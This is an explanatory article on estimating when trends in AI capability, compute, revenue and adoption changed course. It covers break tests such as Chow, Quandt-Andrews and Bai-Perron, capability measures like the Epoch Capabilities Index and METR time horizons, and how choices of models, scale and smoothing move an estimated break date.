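# Dating a sharp transition in AI capability, adoption and economic trends

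## What does it mean to date a transition in AI?

Dating a transition in AI means estimating when a measured quantity, such as the computing power developers use for training or the test scores of their best models, began to follow a new and lasting path. Economists do the same for growth or inflation, and AI analysts have adopted their terms. A trend break is a lasting change in the path of a data series. The break date is the estimated time of that change, and it has a margin of error.

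Proposed dates for a transition in AI span more than a decade. Training compute points to about 2012. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, which found that training compute doubled about every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. Accounts based on public use tend to start in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses test scores to date the change to April 2024 in its data note *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. An investigation of a single developer, Anthropic, by the nonprofit evaluator METR gives October 2025. These dates need not contradict one another, because each is based on a different data series.

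### From computing power to economic output

An indicator series is a set of measurements of one quantity at successive dates. The series that matter for AI track a rough sequence in which developers buy computing power and train models with it, people and firms adopt the models, and any effects then appear in output, productivity and jobs.

A break would probably move down this chain with delays. A data centre takes time to build, and a large training run takes months. Developers then test a model before they release it, and some models stay inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and that the public had not seen when METR reported on 5 November. A series made only of public releases would have missed them. Later in the chain, firms have to buy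 a system, connect it to their records and change how their staff work. Statistical agencies also publish national figures late and then revise them.

These trends are only loosely linked. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability. If nothing else changed, exponential growth in compute would produce a straight line in capability, and faster growth would produce a steeper one. But better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The paper's central estimate is a factor of about six a year, with a range from one to fifty. Capability can therefore speed up even if compute keeps growing at the same rate. METR believes this happened at Anthropic. In the passages quoted by The Indian Express,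 it rules out faster scaling of training compute as the cause and attributes most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research.

Revenue from adoption also pays for the next round of computing power, so a break in a late link of the chain can come before a break in an early one. The order in which breaks appear is therefore weak evidence about what caused what.

### Jumps, kinks and curves

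A series can leave its old path in several ways. We can compare an index that starts at 100 and gains 10 points a year with three alternatives.

| Year | No change | Level jump | Slope change | Steady curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 122 |
| 3 | 130 | 150 | 140 | 136 |
| 4 | 140 | 160 | 160 | 152 |
| 5 | 150 | 170 | 180 | 170 |
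| 10 | 200 | 220 | 280 | 290 |

With a level jump, the index gains an extra 20 points in year three, then goes back to gaining 10 a year. With a slope change, or kink, it gains 20 points a year from year two onwards. With steady curvature, the yearly gain grows by two points every year. This last series speeds up the most in the long run, but no year stands out, so it has no break that can be dated.

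The jump, the kink and the curve are hard to tell apart using only the first five years of data. At that point the jump and the curve are both at 170, and the kink is only 10 points higher. Real measurements are noisy enough to blur differences of a few points. For example, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model of April 2026, a score of about 162, with a 90% interval from 159 to 165. Five years later, the jump and the curve are 70 points apart.

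Actual AI data seem to mix the types. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidate curves to each of four measures of capability. On three of the four, two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before they answer) and one for all other models. The reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. However, several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, and these have no break date.

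The date also depends on the shape of the trend that an analyst assumes. Ho and colleagues fitted a two-piece line to the record-setting models and found a break in April 2024. When Epoch AI draws separate lines for reasoning and other models on its own index, the faster line begins in September 2024, with OpenAI's first reasoning models.

A current dispute over Anthropic depends on the same distinction. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the company's public models alone are consistent with a single step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He argues that the scores of its unreleased models rule this out. A single step would mean a one-time gain followed by a return to the old pace, while a change in slope would mean that the lead over the old trend keeps growing.

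### Why a steady exponential has no bend

Many AI series grow by a roughly constant percentage, which is easy to mistake for a sharp transition on a chart with a linear scale. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and its chart is ten centimetres tall, with today's value at the top. Last year's value sits at five centimetres, the value from two years ago at two and a half, and the value from five years ago at about three millimetres. The line looks nearly flat at first, then seems to turn sharply upward in the last two or three years.

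If the same exponential chart had been drawn five years earlier and scaled to the latest value at that time, the curve would have looked the same, but its apparent bend would have fallen five years earlier. If y(t) = A·e^(gt) and the chart ends at time T, the height of any point relative to the last one is y(t)/y(T) = e^(−g(T−t)), which depends only on how long before the end of the chart the point lies. The apparent bend therefore moves with T and does not correspond to a fixed date.

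A logarithmic scale removes the illusion because it shows equal multiples as equal distances, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. On this scale the same series becomes log y = log A + gt, a straight line with slope g. A lasting change in the growth rate appears as a kink, and a one-off multiplication as a step. For exponential series, the shapes in the table above therefore apply to the logarithm of the quantity.

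On a logarithmic chart, the sum of several series can curve upward even when each series grows at a constant rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd plots the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The line looks nearly straight, but annual growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in the part of 2026 that he covers. He attributes this to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. In a hypothetical example, one company starts with revenue of 100 that triples every year, and another starts with revenue of 10 that grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue goes from 110 to 400, 1,900 and then 12,700, growing by factors of 3.6, 4.8 and 6.7.

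### Two yardsticks for capability

Revenue is measured in dollars and computing power in operations, but capability has no natural unit. Benchmarks, the field's standard tests, can distinguish better systems from worse only within a limited range, because early models score zero on hard benchmarks and recent models get full marks on easy ones. Two research groups have built measures that cover a wider range, and most claims about a speed-up in capability rely on one of these.

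The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number per model. In the words of the method's originators it "stitches" them together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains the principle: a model counts as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. That sounds circular, but an algorithm can solve for both sides at once. Ho and colleagues assume that

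score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, α a number for how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D the model scores 50%. With α at 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. The computer then looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores together, which in the paper meant 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test become comparable through other models that link their tests. Release dates and computing power play no part in the fit, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

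The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every C and D, or stretching them all and shrinking α to match, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the published index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A slope such as "15 points a year" depends on those anchors, but the ratio between an old slope and a new one does not. Whether the step from 120 to 130 is as large as the step from 150 to 160 depends on the S-curve the analysts chose, and a different choice could bend a straight trend or straighten a bent one. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found exceptions in Claude models, which did better than their overall score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a benchmark with images.

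METR's time horizon for an AI model is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is estimated to complete half the time. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from three-second choices (which of these files is a shell script?) to projects that take a person many hours. They paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer, so the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of human time and read off where it crosses 50%. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons over time gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95%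 interval from 166 to 240.

A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours or can be trusted with every two-hour job. The horizons were four to six times shorter when the researchers required 80% success instead of 50%. The tasks are also tidier than most work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* cites METR's own messiness ratings for the longer tasks, which averaged 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 16. None exceeded 8, while writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15.

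When dating a transition, the spacing of the scale matters more than its realism. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. Steady progress would then look like a burst while the best models crossed the easy range. They crossed most of it between GPT-4, at about 5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 50 minutes in February 2025. Several analysts see the trend steepen in the same period. The uneven spacing cannot explain fast growth at longer horizons, but it is a reason to distrust a break date based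 on those two years alone.

The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its capability score with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both measures draw on many of the same models and lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

### What a break date is for

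Analysts use break dates to look for causes. A LessWrong discussion, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, reviews possible explanations for the faster growth of time horizons and rejects training on human feedback because the first models trained that way do not fit the timing. The less precise the date, the weaker this reasoning is. Ho and colleagues estimate a break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, which most analysts credit for the speed-up. Either something else began earlier or the estimate is a few months off. An error of that size is plausible because so few models set records in 2024.

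The date affects forecasts even more directly, because it determines which data an analyst extrapolates. Kwa and colleagues estimated when AI could complete software tasks that take a person a month. Extrapolating the whole trend since 2019 gave a central estimate of mid-2029. Extrapolating only the 2024 and 2025 trend put about half the probability in late 2026 or 2027, though they had little confidence in a trend fitted to only seven models. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a 2026 LessWrong post, reports that time horizons are growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. In two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to nine hours at the slower rate and a hundred hours at the faster one. The post also predicts that the fast growth will fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets, in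 which case neither rate would be safe to extrapolate.

Safety commitments are the most recent use for such dates. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models require, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Based on her reading of her colleagues' findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes more cautiously that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly passed the company's early-warning threshold, and agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. Under such rules, an error of a few months in dating the transition can change which safeguards are required for which models.

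Outsiders can only partly check such a date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

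## How do statistical tests find a break and put a date on it?

A test for a trend break compares how well a single line fits the whole series with how well two separate lines fit the data before and after some date. Two lines have more freedom to follow the data, so they always fit at least as well as one, and the analyst has to judge whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Economists developed these methods largely on growth and productivity figures, and most of the worked examples below use such figures.

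### A date fixed in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the simplest version in 1960. It measures misfit by the sum of squared errors (SSE): take the vertical distance from each observation to the line, square it, and add up the squares. For a series of n observations and a proposed break date T, the steps are:

1. Fit one line to all the data and record its SSE.
2. Fit one line to the data up to T and another to the data after T, and add their errors to get SSE(T).
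3. Compute F = [(SSE − SSE(T)) / k] / [SSE(T) / (n − m)].

Here k is the number of coefficients that may change at the break, and m is the total number in the split model. For a straight line that may change both its level and its slope, k is 2 and m is 4. The numerator is the improvement per extra coefficient, and the denominator is the remaining noise. Without a break, F stays near 1. In a long series with k = 2, it exceeds 3.0 by chance about 5% of the time and 4.6 about 1% of the time.

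Those odds hold only if T comes from outside the data, as the release date of ChatGPT would. An analyst who sees a bend on a chart and then tests for a break there has already chosen a date that favours finding one. Ball warns in *Is U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth Slowing?* that a date picked this way can make the test indicate a break when none exists. An arbitrary date may lie so far from the real break that the test misses it.

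### Searching every date

Richard Quandt proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the break date in advance the same year Chow published his, according to the statistics software maker EViews. The analyst computes F for every possible date and keeps the largest value. Few people used the idea for three decades because nobody knew how large that maximum would get by chance. Donald Andrews worked this out in 1993, and the procedure is now called the Quandt-Andrews test.

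The Quandt-Andrews search needs stricter critical values (the thresholds a statistic must exceed) because testing more dates raises the risk of a false positive. If an analyst tested twenty independent dates at the 5% level, at least one would pass in 64% of series that had no break. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still far above 5%. The econometrician Bruce Hansen's lecture slides, *Structural Breaks* (2012), give the thresholds for the Wald statistic, which is roughly the F statistic multiplied by the number of coefficients free to change. With one such coefficient, the 1% threshold is 12.2 for a search, compared with 6.6 for a date fixed in advance. With seven, it is 26.7 for a search, compared with 18.5 for a fixed date.

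Hansen also recommends leaving the first and last 15% of the observations out of the search, because a line fitted to only a few points can have almost any slope. In a monthly series that covers five years, this excludes the most recent nine months. Analysts who want to check new data as they arrive need separate monitoring methods, such as those Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues developed in *Monitoring Structural Change in Dynamic Econometric Models*.

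Even the stricter thresholds can be too lenient. Hansen tested a seven-coefficient model of US GDP growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest Wald statistic was 27, just over the 1% threshold, with a p-value of 0.008. He then ran a bootstrap, simulating many series with no break but with the same explanatory variables and the same amount of noise, and repeated the search on each. The largest statistic reached 27 in 10.6% of them, so the original result could easily have been chance. Hansen concluded that the search finds far too many breaks in small samples, and his sample had about 200 quarters. AI analysts often have much less data. Kwa and colleagues' faster trend, for example, is based on seven AI models.

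### From the best fit to a margin of error

The estimated break date is the T with the smallest SSE(T). The estimate is more reliable when a plot of SSE(T) against T forms a sharp V, because moving the date even slightly then makes the fit much worse. If the plot forms a shallow basin, many dates fit about equally well. When Hansen tested for a change in average GDP growth, he found a shallow basin with its lowest point in the last quarter of 1980, which he reads as a sign of a weak break or none. When he tested for a change in GDP's volatility, he found a sharp V in 1983, around the start of the unusually calm period that economists call the Great Moderation.

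Jushan Bai derived a confidence interval for the estimated date. In the simplest case, where a series fluctuates independently around an average that shifts once, it is

T ± c·σ²/δ²,

where δ is the size of the shift, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and c is 7.7 for a 90% interval. Suppose quarterly productivity growth, expressed at an annual rate, varies around its average with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the average then rises by 1 point. The interval is 7.7 × 9 = 69 quarters on either side, or 17 years. If the average rose by 3 points instead, the interval would be just under two years on either side.

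The length of the series does not appear in the formula. Data from long before or long after the break improve the estimates of the two averages, but only observations close to the break help to locate it. Waiting for more data therefore makes an analyst more certain that a break occurred, but does not make the estimated date much more precise.

Bai's interval may also be too narrow. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller argue that it misses the true date too often when the break is small or moderate, and they propose an alternative. For GDP growth, Hansen computed a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982 by Bai's method and from 1981 to 2011 by theirs. The second interval excludes the estimated date, late 1980. For volatility, Bai's method gave an interval of three quarters and theirs gave one of thirteen years. Hansen thinks the wider intervals may be too wide and recommends calculating both kinds.

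### Several breaks and the price of each

A search for one break can miss two that cancel out. If growth slows and later recovers, the average before any single date may be close to the average after it. *Structural Breaks in Labor Productivity Growth* (Jimeno, Moral and Saiz, 2006) examines quarterly GDP per hour worked. Its search for one break did not find a significant one in the United States, perhaps for this reason. Its search for several found at least one and estimated dates of about 1973, when growth fell, and 1996–97, when growth recovered.

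Bai and Perron's method finds the set of break dates that gives the smallest total error for each number of breaks. In a series of 650 months, there are about 46 million ways to place three breaks but only about 211,000 different stretches of consecutive months. The algorithm computes the error for each stretch once, then finds the sequence of stretches that covers the whole series with the smallest total error. A faster alternative is to find one break, split the sample there, and search each part for another.

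Extra breaks always reduce the error, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. One option is to test k breaks against k + 1 and stop when the improvement is no longer significant. Another is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a charge for every coefficient:

BIC = n·ln(SSE/n) + p·ln(n),

where p is the number of estimated quantities and lower values are better. A constant that is the same for all the models drops out of the comparison.

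Hansen's *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (2001) applied the new tools to monthly data on US labour productivity in durable-goods manufacturing. The data have since become a teaching example. The *US Labor Productivity* page of the R package strucchange refits them with up to five breaks, using a model in which each month's growth depends on the previous month's.

| Breaks allowed | Estimated dates | BIC |
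|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −4,221 |
| 1 | December 1981 | −4,220 |
| 2 | July 1965, April 1991 | −4,213 |
| 3 | August 1956, November 1965, April 1991 | −4,207 |
| 4 | August 1956, July 1965, December 1981, May 1991 | −4,194 |
| 5 | August 1956, July 1965, September 1973, December 1981, May 1991 | −4,176 |

The BIC is lowest with no break, by about one point. Adding a break in December 1981 reduces the squared error by 2.8%, which lowers the first term of the BIC by 18.3. But the break requires estimating three more quantities (two coefficients and a date), and with 650 months of data each adds ln(650), or about 6.5, for a total of 19.4. The F test, however, finds a significant break. Its F value is 9.2, above the 1% critical value of 7.8 for a break in two coefficients when the date is found by search. A careful analyst could therefore report either a highly significant break or none, depending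 on the rule, and would need to check how sensitive the F value is to changes in volatility.

The dates are no more stable than the verdict, because they change with the number of breaks the model allows. December 1981 is the best single date, but it drops out when the model allows two or three breaks and returns with four. The 1973 slowdown, the most famous break in US productivity, appears only with five. Jimeno and colleagues say Hansen found strong evidence of breaks around 1973 and 1996–97, but the refit of his series does not reproduce that evidence.

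Estimated break dates differ across productivity series. A Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City article from the 1990s, *Has the Productivity Trend…*, fitted connected lines to output per hour in nonfarm business and placed the changes in late 1972, early 1982 and late 1990. It reported a new, steeper trend based on only a few years of data. Jimeno and colleagues, using a different measure and about ten more years of data, dated the same upturn six years later.

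Forecasters mostly need to know when the last break happened. Using only the data after it avoids mixing in the old trend but leaves few observations. Hansen cites work by Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann that found the best forecasts also use some data from before the break. The extra data adds a little bias but reduces noise. Hansen thinks that using only the data after the estimated break works about as well in practice.

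### How a small error in level moves the date

Lines fitted separately to the two parts of a series usually do not meet at the cut. To model a slope change without a jump, analysts force them to meet. In this segmented regression,

y = a + b₁t + (b₂ − b₁)·max(0, t − t*),

the last term is zero before the break date t* and adds the extra slope after it. The computer tries different values of t* and keeps the one with the smallest error. Ho and colleagues' April 2024 break comes from a fit of this kind.

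The precision of such a date follows from school geometry. If the old trend is y = a₁ + b₁t and the new trend is y = a₂ + b₂t, the two are equal where a₁ + b₁t = a₂ + b₂t, which gives

t* = (a₁ − a₂) / (b₂ − b₁).

If the new line is too high by an amount e, a₂ rises by e and the crossing moves earlier by e/(b₂ − b₁). If it is too low by e, the crossing moves later by the same amount. The closer the two slopes are, the further a given error moves the date.

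On a capability index whose slope rises from 8 to 15 points a year, an error of 1 point moves the date by 1/7 of a year, or 1.7 months. If productivity growth rises from 1.5% to 2.5% a year, an error of 1% in the level of productivity moves the date by a year. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the calculation uses logarithms. If time horizons first triple every year and then grow tenfold every year, their slopes in base-10 logarithms are 0.48 and 1. If the evaluators' tasks made all the later horizons look twice as long as they should, the error would be 0.30, and the estimated date would be about seven months too early.

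Averaging over many models removes random errors in individual scores, but not an error that affects all the later models. An error in the slope also shifts the estimated date. Suppose the analyst has two years of data after the break, so the fitted line is most reliable at their midpoint, one year after the true date. If the estimated slope is 13 points a year instead of the true 15, the line meets the old trend 4.8 months too early. If the estimate is 17, they meet 2.7 months too late. The first error is larger because the lower estimate is closer to the old slope, so the gap between the lines closes more slowly going back in time.

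### Trends that wander

The F test assumes that each observation's distance from the trend is independent of the one before. But in most economic series, a month above trend tends to follow another, a pattern called autocorrelation. If 80% of each deviation carries over to the next month, ninety months of data contain about as much information about the average as ten independent observations. An analyst who ignores this overstates the evidence for a shift in the average by a factor of up to nine.

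A random walk is the extreme case, because every deviation carries over in full. For example, productivity might grow by 2% a year on average, with yearly random shocks that have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and permanently change its level. Average growth over ten years would then typically miss 2% by about 0.6 points. Growth rates in two successive decades would differ by more than 1 point about a quarter of the time, even though the process had not changed. On a chart, this looks like two straight stretches with a kink between them. A test on the level of the series will usually find the kink significant, because it counts each year of a long deviation as separate evidence.

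A stable trend with one real break can also be mistaken for a random walk. By the 1980s, many economists had concluded that output and similar series were random walks. In 1989 Perron argued that the standard tests can fail to distinguish the two, and that allowing for a break changed the conclusion for many series. He treated the break dates as known. When Eric Zivot and Andrews estimated the dates from the data instead, the evidence for stable trends weakened. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews the methods that grew out of this debate.

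Analysts can make false breaks less common in two main ways. They can test growth rates instead of levels, as Hansen and Jimeno and colleagues do, so that a permanent shock to the level counts only once, or they can use standard errors that allow for autocorrelation. Both methods also make real breaks harder to detect. Jimeno and colleagues found that US productivity growth became steadier around 1983, and they warn that tests for a change in average growth become unreliable when volatility changes like this. Rules for choosing the number of breaks can also be unreliable. Li (2004) studied Chinese output in *A Quasi-Bayesian Analysis of Structural Breaks* and found that his criterion was valid only for models whose residuals were well behaved.

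AI capability probably behaves partly like a random walk. Developers keep the better training methods they find and build later models with them, so a lucky year raises capability in the years that follow. Measuring the best model so far adds further persistence, because a record stands until another model beats it.

### Pooling several series

An analyst can date a break more precisely by adding more series, while lengthening a series does little. *Testing For and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series* (Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock, 1998) shows that if several series break at the same date, the width of the confidence interval is inversely related to their number. This is because noise may hide the break in one series while another shows it clearly. In the productivity example above, one series dated the break to within 17 years on either side. Four similar series with independent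 noise would narrow this to about four years. If the same shocks hit all four, they contain less separate information and the gain is smaller.

Bai and colleagues applied the method to output growth in three European countries and to US consumption, investment and output. Such narrow intervals are reliable only if the calculations are correct. According to the software company Estima's page *Bai Lumsdaine Stock REStud 1998*, a programming error put the break date in the published European results off by one period.

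Pooling the series assumes that they share one break date. *Common breaks in means and in variances for panel data* (2010) states this assumption and lists cases where it is reasonable, such as an oil price shock that reaches every country's output or a debt crisis that hits every company's shares. A rise in AI capability reaches hiring and output much more slowly. If one series breaks in 2024 and another in 2027, the pooled method still returns a single date. That date will tend to match the series with the clearest break, because moving away from that break adds the most error. The interval around the date will be too narrow, because the formula counts the other series as additional evidence for a date at which it did not change. Econometricians have since developed tests of whether break dates coincide, which an analyst should run before pooling.

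A break can appear in the data well after the event that caused it. In *Dating the Integration of World Equity Markets*, Bekaert, Harvey and Lumsdaine looked for a common break in several financial series for each developing country that opened its stock market to foreign investors. The breaks usually came later than the official reforms, because changing the law had little effect until foreign money arrived.

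An additional series can also move the estimated date of a break instead of making it more precise. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), published by the Reserve Bank of Australia, used a model of the whole economy to estimate when US productivity growth fell. Adding one more series on wages left the estimated size of the fall almost unchanged but moved its date by about a decade, to the early 1980s, which is hard to explain according to the paper. The size of a break can therefore be much more certain than its date.

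### Measuring a jump in years

The tests so far check whether a path changed for good. The research group AI Impacts instead measured how far ahead of schedule single advances in past technologies arrived. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) counts how many years of progress at the old rate a jump equals, then subtracts the years that actually passed. In its example, a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new development now takes it to 800. Those 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to stand well outside it.

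AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found jumps equal to more than ten years of progress in 20 of them. Grace (2020) summarizes the work and counts ten events that caused large, robust jumps and five more that caused moderate, robust ones. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, produced a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a message across the ocean. Nuclear weapons produced a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per weight of explosive. The group chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these frequencies as a rough upper limit for technology in general.

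Two of the cases were from AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that started the boom in deep learning, did not produce one in image recognition, although the earlier trend covered only two years of competition results. No chess program between 1984 and 2018 produced one either. Another AI Impacts article, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, illustrates the group's measure with a 2007 jump in chess of a little over five years.

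Some jumps came with a lasting change of slope. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. A material discovered in 1987 raised it by as much as 140 years of progress at that rate, and afterwards the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Printing shortened the doubling time of book production from 104 years to 43. Growth in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year just after the first jet-propelled car.

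The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve the analyst extends from past data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been following a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential. The measure also divides the jump by the old rate of progress, so the same jump looks larger in a slow trend than in a fast one. On an index that gains 8 points a year, a model would have to land about 80 points above the trend to count as even a moderate discontinuity. That is four times the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

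## How do the choice of indicator, scale and smoothing move the date?

Before running a break test, an analyst has to decide which models to include, what scale to score them on and whether to smooth the resulting series. Each of these decisions can move the estimated date by months, and some can remove the break.

### Which models to count

Most published capability trends use a frontier series, which includes only models that set a new record on release. This suits questions about the best available AI, but the series may contain very few points. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, only three models set a record between March 2023 and April 2024: GPT-4 (126.2), Claude 3 Opus (126.5) and a version of GPT-4 Turbo (127.6). The whole "before" period for a break in 2024 depends on these three scores.

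Selecting different models from the same table changes the trend. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 109.7 in February 2023 and its Llama 3.1-405B scored 129.0 in July 2024, a gain of about 14 points a year. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, added only 4 points, or about 6 a year. Epoch AI finds a speedup at the frontier, from 6 points a year for non-reasoning models to 14 for reasoning models. Meta was catching up and then fell behind, so its scores are a poor guide to the frontier. But a break test on them would show a slowdown at roughly the time the frontier sped up.

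Averaging over all models is riskier still, because the average depends on how many small models developers publish. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which scores 135.8, and Alibaba released a tiny coding model that scores 87.3. Analysts can restrict the series to the main releases of a few large developers, but this leaves fewer points and makes the selection depend on how those companies name their models. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways and reached the same broad conclusion each time. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* checks the time-horizon series more crudely, by deleting a random 20% of the models a few thousand times, and finds that two connected lines still fit better than one.

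Record scores are also biased upward, because the highest measured score often reflects luck as well as capability. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. If equally capable models have independent errors of that size, the highest score will be about 1 point too high on average with two models and 2.8 points too high with ten. If the field at the top grew from two to ten, the record would therefore rise by 1.8 points without any progress. When a slope changes from 8 to 15 points a year, overstating the later scores by that much moves the break date about three months earlier. The top is in fact crowded, with four models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between April and July 2026 scoring within 1.5 points of one another.

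New records also come more often than they used to. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. This can look like faster progress if the analyst carries each record forward until the next one. Suppose the best model that developers could release improves steadily by 12 points a year. The public record would trail it by an average of 6 points with yearly releases and half a point with monthly releases. Moving from yearly to monthly releases would therefore raise the average record by 5.5 points, even though research had not sped up. Drawing a sloping line from one record to the next removes most of this effect.

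Changes in the delay between training and release also affect the measured slope. If models that finish training over twelve months are released over fifteen months, because the later ones wait longer, a true slope of 15 points a year looks like 12. A series of internal models avoids this problem, but outsiders can't reproduce it. Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, combines internal and external benchmarks, according to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The AECI can therefore differ from the public index because of the tests as well as the models.

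### A scale without natural units

Suppose the slope of an index rises from 8 to 15 points a year just as the best model reaches 128. Another analyst could count each point above 128 as only 8/15 of a point. Both scales rank every model in the same order, but progress on the second scale follows a straight line. We can't determine from the ranking which scale is right.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that most benchmark scores have this weakness, because a benchmark is usually a mix of tasks that its designers chose and weighted by judgement. FrontierMath, for example, has 300 hard mathematics problems, so a jump of 20 percentage points means a model solved 60 more of them. The model might have improved at mathematics in general because of a better training method, or it might have learned one skill that 60 similar problems all needed. Combining benchmarks helps less than it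 seems to, because they resemble one another. The essay suggests 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be worth only about three independent observations.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Other quantities need not be linear in the ECI. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a steady rise of 14 points a year would mean that time horizons grew sevenfold every year, so the same models would follow a straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve in time horizon.

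Whether a turning point exists can depend on the shape of the fitted curve and the scale used. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's horizons, h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling, to estimate the inflection point, when growth in hours is fastest. On a logarithmic scale, the same curve has no inflection point because its slope, δ₁(1 − σ), falls from the start. The fit also minimises squared errors in the horizons themselves, so a 10% miss on a ten-hour horizon, which is an error of one hour, counts for more than a complete miss on a horizon of a few minutes. The result therefore depends mostly on the longest horizons, which are also the hardest to measure.

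The essay *General capability* challenges the 2024 break most directly. It argues that the speed-up in both the ECI and time horizons may come from one shared measurement artefact, which could arise because newer tests rely more on long chains of reasoning. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time. Long tasks can therefore show a large gap between models that score about the same on short ones. If testing of the top models shifted from mostly short tasks to mostly long ones in 2024, steady improvement could look like a sudden speed-up.

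The ECI gives each benchmark its own sharpness value, which should remove part of this distortion, but only if all benchmarks follow the same basic S-curve, with allowance for stretching or shifting. The index also assumes that old and new tests measure the same ability. If benchmark designers switched to reasoning tests just as developers began to train reasoning models, the index would give more weight to what the new models do best.

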